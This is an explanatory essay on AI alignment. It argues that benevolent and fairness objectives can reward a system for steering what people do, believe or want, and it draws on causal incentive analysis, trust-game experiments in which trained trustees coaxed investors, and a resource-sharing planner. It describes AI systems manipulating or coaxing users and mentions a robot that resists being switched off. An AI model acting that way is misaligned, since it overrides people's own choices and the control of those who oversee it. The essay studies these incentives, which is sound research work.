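# Why benevolent or fairness objectives can still reward influencing the people served

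## When a goal rewards influence

A benevolent objective scores an AI system, or any other planner, by how well the people it serves fare, and a fairness objective scores it by how equal those people's outcomes are. Both can reward the system for influencing people, which means changing what they do, believe or want compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Both can also reward it for keeping people involved, since the good outcomes of someone who leaves may no longer count. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want from them. It comes up in practice with recommender systems, health and tutoring apps, and chatbots that learn from their users' approval.

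People usually expect a system with a kind goal to act kindly, and think the hard part is giving it that goal. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, gave a well-known recent version of this view. He told a conference that technology companies should give their models "maternal instincts", so that a system far more capable than people would protect them as a mother protects a baby (Fortune, 2025). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called this a simplified form of a design he had advocated for years, which would build in fixed objectives and guardrails, including empathy and subservience to humans (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). Hinton was still repeating the idea in 2026, saying that people need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

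The comparison with a mother is a good one, but it makes the proposal less reassuring. A mother who cares only about her child's welfare spends much of the day changing what the child does, believes and wants. She gets the child to brush their teeth and go to bed, teaches them that the stove is hot, and tries to get them to like vegetables. She does this because she cares, and would leave the child alone more if she didn't. This doesn't make Hinton's proposal a bad one, but it does mean that a system could work hard to change people because it cares about them.

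### Four premises

An objective is the quantity that training or design maximizes. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts it so that actions with high reward become more frequent. A planner instead uses a model of the world to calculate which policy should score best. The horizon is the number of future steps whose results count towards the score.

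Philosophers distinguish final goals from instrumental goals, which are means to something else. A commuter's final goal is to be at work, and catching the bus is an instrumental goal because being on the bus is otherwise worth nothing to her. Influencing people can likewise be a means of achieving a benevolent objective, even if the objective never mentions influence.

The argument runs as follows.

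1. The system's score depends on how people fare over time.
2. How people fare depends partly on what they do, believe or want.
3. The system can affect what they do, believe or want.
4. Training or planning selects the policies that score highest.

So the objective rewards influence wherever influence adds more to the score than it costs.

A hypothetical walking app is scored on the sum of a user's daily wellbeing, rated from 0 to 10, over T days. Left alone, the user scores 6 every day, for a total of 6T. If the app nags on the first day, the user scores only 4 that day because nagging is unpleasant, but then takes up walking and scores 7 on every later day. The total is 4 + 7(T − 1), or 7T − 3, which exceeds 6T when T is greater than 3. Over 30 days, nagging yields 207 and leaving the user alone yields 180. More generally, suppose influence lowers the first day's score by c and, with probability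 p, raises the score by g on every later day. It increases the expected total when p × g × (T − 1) > c. With the numbers above, a one-in-ten chance that the user listens is enough over 30 days, because the expected gain of 2.9 exceeds the first-day loss of 2.

The premises are not equally secure. Premise 1 is close to a definition of a benevolent objective, apart from the words "over time". If the objective covered only a single day, nagging would no longer help meet it, though flattery still might, because it lifts the mood at once. Premise 2 is hard to deny, because a measure of welfare would be strange if it didn't depend on whether people exercised, trusted their doctor or liked their work. If welfare is measured by how far people get what they want, changing what they want is another way to raise the measure. How well premise 3 holds depends on the product. A chatbot that talks with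 someone every evening has many more ways to alter their opinions than software that routes ambulances. Premise 4 is an idealisation and the most open to doubt.

An objective doesn't have to be benevolent to reward influence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a question-answering system that is rewarded only for being right. If such a system has a good reputation and predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and the company may go bankrupt as a result. The system is then rewarded for a correct answer, so its objective has rewarded a change in what investors believe. A benevolent objective makes premise 2 almost impossible to avoid. The owner of a question-answering system can stick to questions that people's reactions won't affect, such as tomorrow's weather, but a welfare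 objective is always about people's lives.

### What does not follow

The conclusion is only about scores. It does not show that the influence does harm, and it may do none in the walking app, where the user has one bad day and then 29 better ones. It also does not show that a real system will learn to exert the influence its objective rewards.

An agent can learn to do something other than what it was rewarded for, as researchers have shown in the video game CoinRun. The agent has to get past obstacles and collect a coin, which by default is always at the right-hand end of the level. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) discusses what happened when earlier researchers moved the coin. The trained agent ran past it to the end of the level, even when the coin was directly in front of it. It had been rewarded for collecting coins but had learned to run right. Agents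 trained on levels with coins in many different places did learn to collect them.

That result is sometimes reassuring and sometimes worrying. A health app might never find the manipulative strategy that would score best. But an app that trained only on users who benefited from exercise might learn to get people exercising whether or not it helps them, and keep pushing a user with a torn ligament. It would then exert influence that its objective did not reward.

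Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) state in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. This assumption becomes safer as systems become more capable, which is a reason to look at the incentives before systems reach that capability.

### Drawing the incentive

Premises 2 and 3 together describe a causal chain in which the system affects something about people, and that something affects the score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test for such chains. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of a decision problem in which each variable is a node and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. One node stands for the system's decision, one or more stand for utility (the score that the system maximises), and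 the rest stand for facts about the world. An arrow into the decision marks information that the system has when it decides, and the arrows never form a loop. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the same notation to a different problem, getting an AI system to report what it knows.

The diagram below adapts an example from Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, in which a machine-learning system gives diet advice to improve a user's fitness. Square brackets mark the decision, and angle brackets mark the utility.

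```
              Weather
                 |
                 v
[Advice] ---> Exercise ---> <Health>
                 |
                 v
         Dirty gym clothes
```

A diagram of this kind records only which things affect which. A model adds numbers to the diagram, such as how likely the user is to act on advice and how much good a walk does. The test relies on many different models having the same diagram.

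Carey and colleagues first consider whether the system would score higher if it could magically control some variable. With the weather it would, since fine weather gets people out of the house. But the system can change things only through its decision, so they then consider whether its choice of decision affects the score by way of that variable. If it does, the system has what they called a control incentive, which the 2021 paper renamed an instrumental control incentive.

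In symbols, let U be the score, X the variable of interest, and X_d the value that X would have taken had the system made decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some situation s can arise in which some alternative decision d gives

E[U with X replaced by X_d | s] ≠ E[U | s]

where E[… | s] is the average over everything still uncertain in situation s. The replacement touches X and whatever follows from X. All other effects of the decision stay as the optimal policy left them. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, give a more pictorial reading. Imagine that the decision comes in two copies, one acting on the world only through X and the other acting through everything else. If the copy that works through X can alter the score, the incentive exists.

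In a numerical example, the weather is fine half the time. Users who get advice exercise only in fine weather, and the others never exercise. Health is 7 with exercise and 6 without, but the advice is irritating and lowers health by 0.2, so the diagram gains a direct arrow from advice to health. Average health is 6.5 − 0.2 = 6.3 with advice and 6 with silence, so the best policy is to advise. The test keeps the advice and the irritation but gives exercise the value it would have had under silence, which is none. Average health then falls from 6.3 to 5.8, so there is an instrumental control incentive on exercise.

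If the penalty for irritation rises to 0.6, advising scores 5.9 and the best policy is to keep quiet, which scores 6. But if exercise took the value it would have had under advice, with no advice and no irritation, the score would be 6.5. Because these last two scores differ, the instrumental control incentive on exercise remains even though the best policy leaves the user alone. The formal notion is therefore weaker than an incentive to influence in the ordinary sense, where the policies that score best work by influencing people. It indicates that the system can affect exercise and that exercise affects the score. Whether advising is worth the irritation is a separate calculation, which uses p, g and c.

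### What a path proves

Finding these incentives requires no arithmetic. *Agent Incentives* gives a criterion that checks the diagram for a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, from the decision through X to the utility. Exercise lies on such a path. The weather doesn't, because no arrow leads to it from the advice, and dirty gym clothes don't, because no arrow leads from them to health. Health meets the criterion trivially because it is the end of the path.

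The criterion is sound and complete. Soundness means that if a diagram has no path from the decision through X to the utility, no model with that diagram has the incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the system decides, so replacing it with X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X doesn't affect the utility.

The criterion is also complete, meaning that wherever there is a path, at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. In one such model, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the score is 1 if a 1 reaches the end and 0 otherwise. The only optimal decision is then 1, and replacing X with the value it would have had under a decision of 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

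So a path shows that some model with that structure has the incentive, but the model of a particular user may not have it. Someone who deletes every notification unread fits the same diagram as someone who obeys every one, yet the app gains nothing by advising the first person. A path also doesn't show the size of an effect. The arrow from exercise to health looks the same whether a walk adds five points or a thousandth of a point. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list this among the limits of the approach and leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

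The test is therefore better at showing that an objective does not create an incentive than at showing that it does. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) presents the results this way, as criteria for ruling out incentives using the diagram's structure alone. But ruling one out is only as reliable as the diagram, and every missing arrow is an assumption about the world. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of Super Mario, where the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. Someone drawing a diagram of the game would be unlikely to include the possibility that a player's moves could rewrite the score.

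The theorem also doesn't fully match the first premise, because it covers a single decision, while a system scored on how people fare over time usually makes many. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways around this. One is to treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision made at the start. This works when there is one agent, but we can no longer tell which of its later actions carries the incentive. The other is to study one decision and hold all the others fixed, which is doubtful when other people would adapt. For example, a user may start lying about their walks if an app starts nagging them.

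### Incentive, intention and side effect

Having an incentive to cause an outcome is different from acting on that incentive, and both are different from causing the outcome as a side effect. Ward and colleagues define intention to make this distinction. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob wouldn't start the fire, so he intends the payout. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still want the fire, so he doesn't intend the loss of the car, even though he foresees it.

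Means count as intended under this definition. In another of the paper's examples, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is made. It would skip any of these steps if the result were assured. An app that raises health by getting people to exercise also intends the exercise. The definition does not require feelings or consciousness.

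Applied to the health app, the three ideas come apart like this:

| Variable | Instrumental control incentive | Intended by the best policy | Changed by the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, irritation costs 0.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Exercise, irritation costs 0.6 | yes | no | no |
| Dirty gym clothes, irritation costs 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| Weather | no | no | no |

Ward and colleagues prove that intention obeys the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, so there can be no intention where there is no path. Intention concerns the reasons for the agent's policy, whereas the incentive concerns whether influence through that variable would matter to the score. This difference is why the second row of the table can read yes, no, no.

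Their definition also suggests a test for intent, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They tried it on GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When instructed to make a user say "banana", the model hinted at long yellow fruit and stopped once the user had said the word. If the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. These results match common sense. The researchers then asked the model to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, which it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers suggest that the model may not have recognised what the French text was about until the user named it, or that the extra sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being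 harmless. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so inferring intentions from behaviour calls for some caution.

The third row, the gym clothes, matters because the same reasoning applies to harmful side effects such as shame. Suppose the app's advice leaves the user ashamed of their body, and the health score takes no account of shame. The app has no instrumental control incentive on shame, because no path runs from shame to the utility, but the user is still ashamed. Carey introduces a broader notion for such cases, the impact incentive, which covers influence as a means and influence as a predictable side effect of doing well on the objective.

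Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* showed the limits of the narrower notion by criticising a proposal from the 2020 paper. The proposal cut a path out of a recommender system's objective so that the system would gain nothing from changing users' opinions. In Armstrong and Gorman's example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive mace. The match changes how highly the newcomer rates the mace and also teaches the newcomer how to use one. Because the two changes are so closely tied, a system that gets no credit for the change of opinion can predict the same sale from the change in skill, and keep pushing the mace. The 2020 paper's authors agreed that a system may still influence a variable it has no control incentive over, and said they had added the word "instrumental" for this reason. Armstrong and Gorman's side held that the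 danger was greater than a side effect, since the system could learn to behave just as if it were manipulating people on purpose. They are right that the difference between a side effect and deliberate manipulation may matter little to the person being influenced.

### The good doctor

An obvious objection is that a test for dangerous objectives looks too broad to be useful if it flags any good doctor. A doctor's advice (the decision) affects whether patients take their tablets (X), which affects their health (the utility). The test also flags teachers and Hinton's mother.

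An example from Ward and colleagues illustrates the complaint. A user told GPT-4 that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4's answer was to call emergency services at once and not to self-treat. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, the answer changed to a recommendation of 325 milligrams of aspirin, provided that the user had no allergy. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to make the user seek help. This is intended influence on what a person does, but it is for that person's good, and there is no reason to want less of it.

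The complaint is right that the test doesn't detect wrongdoing. But a version that cleared every doctor would be useless, because a doctor's success normally depends partly on whether patients take their medicine. The test shows where a search for higher scores will look for improvements. It doesn't show which improvements the search will find, because the same two arrows represent a calm explanation, a frightening exaggeration and a lie.

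A small model from the same paper shows how little may separate a helpful policy from a manipulative one. A recommender system scores 1 if the user watches what it suggests and 0 if not. The user likes either comedy or drama, and the system knows which. It can offer the genre the user likes or addictive material that the user will watch regardless. Ward and colleagues call the first policy helpful and the second manipulative, but both score 1 every time. The paper does not consider errors, but if the system misread the user's taste one time in ten, the helpful policy would average 0.9 and the manipulative one would still score 1, so the objective would favor manipulation.

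That model maximises watch time, which is hardly a benevolent goal, but a benevolent goal can reward influence in the same way. Suppose a frank explanation persuades 55 patients in 100 to take a tablet that would help them, and a frightening exaggeration persuades 60. If the score counts only the patients' health, and the fright does less harm than the five extra treatments do good, the exaggeration scores higher. Whether it would be wrong is an old question in the ethics of paternalism, but most human doctors would not consider it. Training, law, the patient's right to refuse and ordinary scruples rule out such options before doctors compare results. An optimiser has none of these restraints unless someone builds them into its objective or removes the option.

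## Equalising outcomes in a repeated trust game

A system with a fairness objective can often make outcomes equal just by dividing something evenly, without changing anyone's mind, so it may have less reason to influence people than a system with a benevolent objective. But it can divide only what it controls. If people hold the rest and decide for themselves how much to put in, persuading them to put in more may be the only way to make outcomes equal.

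Economists and psychologists have long studied a game with this structure, in which every outcome is a sum of money. Researchers have also trained a program to equalise earnings in the game and then had it play with real people.

### The game and the gap

Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, give the rules of the ten-round trust task, which hundreds of pairs of people have played. One player is the investor and the other is the trustee. In each round the investor receives 20 units and sends the trustee any amount x, from nothing to all 20. The experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then returns a fraction r of the tripled amount and keeps the rest. The trustee has no other income, so if the investor sends nothing, the trustee earns nothing. In one round, then:

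```
investor earns   20 - x + 3xr
trustee earns    3x - 3xr
gap              20 - 4x + 6xr     (investor minus trustee)
```

In what follows, an equaliser is a trustee whose score depends only on how small the gap is, whichever player is ahead. The gap is zero when r = (2x − 10)/(3x), and there are many ways to get there:

| Investor sends | Trustee returns | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | nothing | 15 |
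| 10 | one third (10 of 30) | 20 |
| 20 | one half (30 of 60) | 30 |

If the investor sends x and the players end up with equal earnings, each has 10 + x. An equaliser gets the same score at 15 each as at 30 each, but it can equalise earnings only if the investor sends at least 5. If the investor sends 2, for example, the investor has 18 left and the trustee has 6, and any repayment would widen that gap of 12.

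The same algebra applies to the whole game. If the investor sends X units over ten rounds and gets P units back, the total gap is 200 − 4X + 2P. Equality requires X to be at least 50. Each extra unit sent moves the gap by 4 in the trustee's favour, and each unit repaid moves it by 2 in the investor's favour. So a trustee who is behind can narrow the gap by repaying a unit now if that leads the investor to send more than half a unit extra later.

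This two-round example uses invented numbers. Suppose the investor sends 2 units each time and gets nothing back. The gap is 12 in each round and 24 in total. Now suppose the trustee returns 4.5 of the 6 units received in the first round, or 75%. The first-round gap grows to 21. But the investor is pleased and sends 10 units in the second round, and the trustee keeps all 30 units received. The second-round gap is −20, so the total gap is 1.

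This is a great success by the standard of equality. The trustee finishes with 31.5 units instead of 12, but some of the equality comes from a loss to the investor, whose behaviour changed and who finishes with 32.5 units instead of 36.

### A trustee trained to be fair

The illustration assumes that a good repayment makes people send much more. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, as part of a larger project on programs that learn to steer people's choices. They call the programs adversaries, but note that the same method can serve cooperative ends. To show this, they trained one trustee to be fair.

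Training a program on live players would have taken far too many games, so the researchers first built a model to imitate a human investor. They recruited 232 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play against a trustee that repaid at random. These investors generally sent more after the trustee had returned a larger share in the previous round. The researchers then fitted a small recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to predict each investment from the history of the game.

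Next they froze the network and trained two trustees against it by reinforcement learning. Each trustee could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it held. Before choosing, it received the round number, the latest investment, the network's memory state and the network's predicted probabilities for the investor's choices. One trustee, MAX, got a reward in every round equal to the money it kept. The other, FAIR, got a reward only after the tenth round, equal to minus the absolute difference between the two players' total earnings. This reward did not directly favour generosity or high investment, so FAIR could learn to be generous early only if that helped to shrink the final gap.

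Finally, both trustees played with new people, 209 for MAX and 155 for FAIR. The network tracked each person's moves, so the trustee always had a current summary of that player. Participants received 40 cents plus one cent for every unit they earned.

Both trustees did what their objectives rewarded. MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee, and FAIR ended with a significantly smaller gap than MAX or the random trustee. MAX and FAIR both did slightly worse with people than with the network. Dezfouli and colleagues think this may partly reflect differences between the groups of participants.

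MAX started with high repayments, returning up to 75% when an investor sent very little in an early round, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. FAIR repaid more than MAX overall, and people's investments rose as the game went on. When an investor sent about 10 units, FAIR returned about 30%, which leaves both players with roughly 20. When an investor sent less than 5, FAIR made high repayments in the early rounds, as MAX did, and later repaid in proportion to what it received. The researchers conclude that FAIR was "adjusting repayments to guide the investors' actions to high values" so that it could balance the totals, rather than balancing each round separately.

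The smaller gap alone would not support this conclusion. A trustee that repays at random returns half on average, so an investor who sends x earns an average of 20 − x more than the trustee each round. If the investor always sends 10, the gap reaches about 100 units over the game. A trustee that always returned a third to this investor would remove the whole gap without changing anyone's behaviour.

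Uneven repayments are also weak evidence, because FAIR could repay only in steps of a quarter. To return a third on average, it would have to return 25% in two rounds out of three and 50% in the other. High early repayments to people who had sent less than 5 are better evidence. The trustee is not ahead at that stage, so these repayments widen the gap, and they can improve the final score only by raising later investments.

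It is unclear how much of FAIR's success came from this, because the experiment lacked the natural comparison, a trustee that balanced each round separately. Many participants may also have needed little persuading. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reused the human data, puts MAX's earnings from people at 273 units. A trustee can earn at most three times what it receives, so people must have sent MAX at least 91 units on average. MAX had encouraged them with its early repayments, but 91 is well above the 50 that equality requires. The incentive to coax was probably strongest with people who sent very little.

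### Is this just being trustworthy?

Calling any of this a problem sounds odd, because a trustee who repays generously is being trustworthy and an investor who then sends more is responding sensibly to the evidence. The money is real and nobody has lied. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency whose researcher led the work, took a similar view of the cooperative case when it announced that the method could also "build trust".

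Generous repayment is ambiguous, though, because trustees with quite different motives have reason to make it. Hula and colleagues simulated players who differed in how far ahead they planned, how deeply they reasoned about the other player, and how much guilt they felt. Guilt here is the penalty a player attaches to being ahead. For a trustee, it enters like this:

value of a round = own earnings − guilt × (own lead over the investor, if any)

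Returning one unit lowers the trustee's payoff by 1 and their lead over the investor by 2. Future rounds aside, a trustee who is ahead gains from sharing only if their guilt level is above 0.5. The researchers compared guilt levels of 0, 0.4 and 1, so only trustees at the highest level would share without the prospect of gains in later rounds.

Yet trustees with a guilt of either 0.4 or 1 often began by returning more than the fair split, which the researchers call coaxing, if they planned several rounds ahead and anticipated the investor's reactions. Coaxing led to lasting cooperation when guilt was 1, but trustees at 0.4 later exploited the investor. In one set of simulations, an investor who didn't reason about the trustee's view of the game believed almost to the end that a 0.4 trustee was the guiltier type, while an investor who reasoned more deeply grew cautious sooner. Trustees who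 planned only two rounds ahead were worse at coaxing and then exploiting investors because they turned greedy too early.

Another simulated trustee had a guilt of 1 but no model of its own effect on the investor. Its preference for a fair split was as strong as any other trustee's, yet it repaid too little to raise investment. So a preference for fairness produces coaxing only when combined with foresight about how other people will respond.

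Human trustees also coax investors. A NEJM Clinician summary of a study of people with borderline personality disorder and healthy volunteers describes how trustees often raise their repayment after a round of low cooperation to win the investor back. Most people would rightly call this repairing a relationship. So if FAIR does wrong, it can't be simply because it tries to raise investment.

Ward and colleagues' test for intention is one way to tell whether a trustee repays out of duty or as a means of raising investment. If the investor were certain to send plenty anyway, a trustee that thinks it owes the investor a share each round would still pay it, but one that repays only to raise investment would have no reason to pay early.

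Zhang and colleagues unintentionally came close to running this test when they repeated their procedure with language models as investors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each played 200 games with a random trustee. The researchers fitted a network to each model's choices, trained MAX and FAIR trustees against that network, and ran 50 games for each pairing. GPT-3.5 kept investing heavily even when it got little or nothing back in the early rounds. The FAIR trustee trained for it withheld money early and repaid more in later rounds to even out the totals. With people, who respond more to repayment, FAIR repaid generously at first, then lowered its repayment rate from the third round onwards while their investments stayed high.

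We would expect this if early generosity was a means of raising investment. The comparison is imperfect because the two FAIR trustees were trained separately. Early and late repayments also give the same final score against an investor who sends plenty regardless, so the late repayments may have arisen by chance in training. Still, a trustee that followed a rule of repaying investors as the game went on would not have delayed repayment.

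The other results show how much the opportunity for influence depends on the person, or model, on the other side:

| Investor | With MAX | With FAIR |
|---|---|---|
| People | MAX earned 273 | Both sides earned well |
| GPT-3.5 | MAX earned 377 | Kept investing; repayment came late |
| Gemini-1.5 | MAX earned 205, the model 224 | Moderate, steady investment |
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | MAX earned less than the models | Investment fell; both sides earned little |

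In the games with random repayments, DeepSeek-V3 barely changed its investments in response to what it got back, so a trustee could do little to influence them. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so these results are little guide to how current ones would play. But they show that the same fairness objective can produce coaxing with one investor and late repayment with another.

So the objection is right about the outcome in the human games, where people who trusted FAIR generally got a good return and an even share. But FAIR's training did not reward it for deserving that trust. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, a 2026 study that uses the trust game to examine language models, argues that people's trust in a model should match what the model deserves, because maximising trust risks overreliance. Neither MAX nor FAIR had any incentive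 to bring about that match. Someone who sent 4 units in the first round and got most of the tripled sum back would have struggled to tell which one they were playing with. Whether FAIR's behaviour amounts to manipulation depends on the definition, which is a matter for the ethics of paternalism.

### Scoring each round or the whole game

FAIR received its score only at the end, so it could allow a large gap early and make up for it later. Scoring it more often might seem a natural fix.

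Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, explain the choice with an example about vaccines. A programme with 80,000 doses for countries A and B could send A 20,000 doses a month for two months and then do the same for B, or send each country 10,000 doses a month for four months. Both plans deliver 40,000 doses to each country, but under the first, B waits two months while A is protected. Long-term fairness is assessed only at the end of the process, so it rates the plans equally. Periodic fairness, assessed at regular intervals, and anytime fairness, assessed after every step, can both distinguish the plans.

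In these terms, FAIR had a long-term fairness objective. The two-round illustration shows what other ways of scoring would do. As before, the investor sends 2 and then 2 again if nothing comes back, or 2 and then 10 after a repayment of 75%. The table adds up the size of the gaps under each method, so lower numbers are better:

| What counts | No repayment | Coax, then keep everything | Coax, then return a third |
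|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in total earnings at the end | 24 | 1 | 21 |
| Gap in running totals, after each round | 12 + 24 = 36 | 21 + 1 = 22 | 21 + 21 = 42 |
| Gap within each round, taken separately | 12 + 12 = 24 | 21 + 20 = 41 | 21 + 0 = 21 |

In every row, some coaxing strategy beats repaying nothing. Scoring the rounds separately changes which strategy is best, because the trustee can no longer offset an early sacrifice by keeping everything later. It now does best to coax the investor and then share evenly. This still rewards influence, though it looks much nicer, and the reward is stronger in a longer game. If the investor would keep sending 10 after the first repayment, the separate gaps over ten rounds would total 21 with coaxing and 120 without.

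The incentive disappears only if the trustee's score for each decision counts only the current round. The trustee then compares a gap of 12 with a gap of 21 and returns nothing. But an investor who sends 2 units and gets nothing back is unlikely to send more next time, so the short-sighted trustee still influences the investor as a side effect and probably prolongs the inequality. It resembles Hula and colleagues' fair-minded trustee that has no model of its own influence.

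Long-term fairness also requires memory because, as Alamdari and colleagues point out, whether a decision is fair can depend on everything that came before it. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) argues that learning from the full history becomes computationally intractable in long tasks, and proposes giving past allocations less weight. The trust game lasted only ten rounds, but FAIR's inputs did not include the players' running totals. FAIR had to rely on the memory of a network built to predict investments, which may have kept only a rough record of who was ahead. This may explain some of the remaining gap.

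### Equal and poor

Scoring equality more often doesn't fix an equaliser's other weakness, which is that it scores 15 each and 30 each the same. It can even score higher when both players are poorer. Suppose there is a single round and the trustee can repay only in steps of 25%, as FAIR did. If the investor sends 5 and the trustee returns nothing, both have 15. If the investor sends 10, the trustee's most equal option is to return 25%, which leaves the investor with 17.5 and the trustee with 22.5. Both are better off, but the score is worse because the gap is now 5. This matters less in the full game, where the trustee can offset such gaps over ten rounds.

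Philosophers call the general problem levelling down. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin illustrates it with a world in which half the people are blind. Blinding everyone else would make that world more equal, but most people find it abominable to suggest that this would improve it in any respect. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin credits Derek Parfit with naming the objection in a 1991 lecture, though opponents of egalitarianism had raised it long before.

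Temkin nevertheless defends equality by rejecting the principle the objection depends on, that one situation can't be better than another if it is better for nobody. In Temkin's view, undeserved inequality is unfair, and unfairness is bad even when removing it benefits no one. But Temkin treats equality as one ideal among several, so an egalitarian can say that blinding people would improve the world in one respect and still be a terrible thing to do. This defence doesn't work for an objective that contains only equality, such as FAIR's reward, which had no term for how much the players earned.

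Fairness rules for decisions about groups are a close parallel in machine learning. One common rule, demographic parity, requires a system to give the same proportion of each group a positive decision, such as a place on a screening programme. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a system can meet this rule by approving everyone, no one, or the same share of each group in between. Developers usually choose the most accurate system that is equal enough, and the way to reach that equality with the least loss of accuracy is often to make things worse for the group that was doing better.

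The paper describes hypothetical software that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can first flag more Black patients as high risk, which causes some false alarms. Once they have done this as much as they think acceptable, they can narrow the remaining difference only by missing more cancers among white patients, which doesn't help any Black patients.

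FAIR avoided this kind of result with people, since both sides earned well. Its objective did not reward high earnings, so they need another explanation. Most likely, FAIR encouraged high investment because it gave the trustee more control over the gap between the investor's earnings and its own, and the high earnings were a fortunate by-product. If the investor sends x, the trustee can set the round's gap (investor's earnings minus trustee's) anywhere from 20 − 4x to 20 + 2x by choosing how much to return. When the investor sends 5, the range is 0 to 30, so the trustee can't reduce any lead the investor already has. When the investor sends 20, the range is −60 to 60, so the trustee has plenty of room to correct earlier gaps in either direction.

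An investor who never sends anything keeps 200 units over the game. If the totals are equalised, each player finishes with 100 + X, where X is the total the investor sends, so the investor does better than by sending nothing only if X is above 100. Suppose a cautious investor would have sent 20 units in all and got nothing back, finishing with 180. If the trustee coaxes that investor into sending 50 and then equalises the totals, the investor finishes with 150, and the other 150 goes to the trustee, which in this experiment was a computer program.

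Adding a reward for the players' combined earnings to the objective would make 30 each score higher than 15 each. But repayments only move money between the players. Their combined earnings in a round are always 20 + 2x, where x is the amount the investor sends, so the trustee can raise that part of its score only by getting the investor to send more.

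## Maximising group welfare and keeping people taking part

A planner that serves a group over many rounds can also raise total welfare by keeping people taking part longer. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner to maximise the total that four players took home from a game whose money could run out. The planner's score depended both on how much people earned in each round and on how many rounds they played.

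### Living off a shared pool

The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the planner offers each player a share of it, which may be nothing. The player gives back as much of the offer as they like and keeps the rest. Whatever they give back grows by 40% and goes into the pool. If the pool is empty, nobody earns anything more.

Suppose the planner hands out all 200 units. If the players keep everything, they earn 200 in total and the game ends. If they give back 143, those units grow to 200 and the next round starts with a full pool. Together the players then keep only 57 units a round, but they earn nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. So an objective based only on people's earnings rewards the planner for getting them to keep less now.

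Each player, though, does best in the short run by keeping more and leaving the others to refill the pool. The researchers compared their planner with fixed rules that share out the whole pool according to a weight w:

```
offer = w × pool / 4  +  (1 − w) × pool × (player's share of last round's returns)
```

The equal rule (w = 1) gives everyone a quarter of the pool, whatever they gave back. Under the proportional rule (w = 0), a player who supplied a third of the returns gets a third of the pool. This rewards giving, but a player who gives back nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, so they have nothing left to give and are permanently excluded. The mixed rule sets w at 0.5.

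The researchers trained the planner much like the MAX and FAIR trustees, against neural networks that imitated the players in 537 recorded games. Then 160 new groups of four people played 40 rounds each, without knowing how many rounds to expect. Forty groups played under the planner and 40 under each of the three fixed rules.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between two people's totals, over all possible pairs, divided by twice the mean total. It is 0 when everyone has the same total. With four players, it reaches 0.75 when one player has everything, and it is 0.25 when the totals are 40, 80, 120 and 160.

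| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

(The paper's wording, "55% of these", could refer only to the games that lasted, but 55% comes to a whole number of games only as a share of all 40.)

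Players earned about 150% more in total under the trained planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules. The equal rule did worst. Most of its pools collapsed, so its Gini coefficient was low because players earned similarly small amounts.

### Short exclusions

The trained planner often cut players off, but only briefly. A player who gave back little typically got nothing for one to five rounds and then received a generous offer, which Koster and colleagues say was "presumably to coax players back into the game". They compare this to strategies that do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by punishing a betrayal and then quickly forgiving it.

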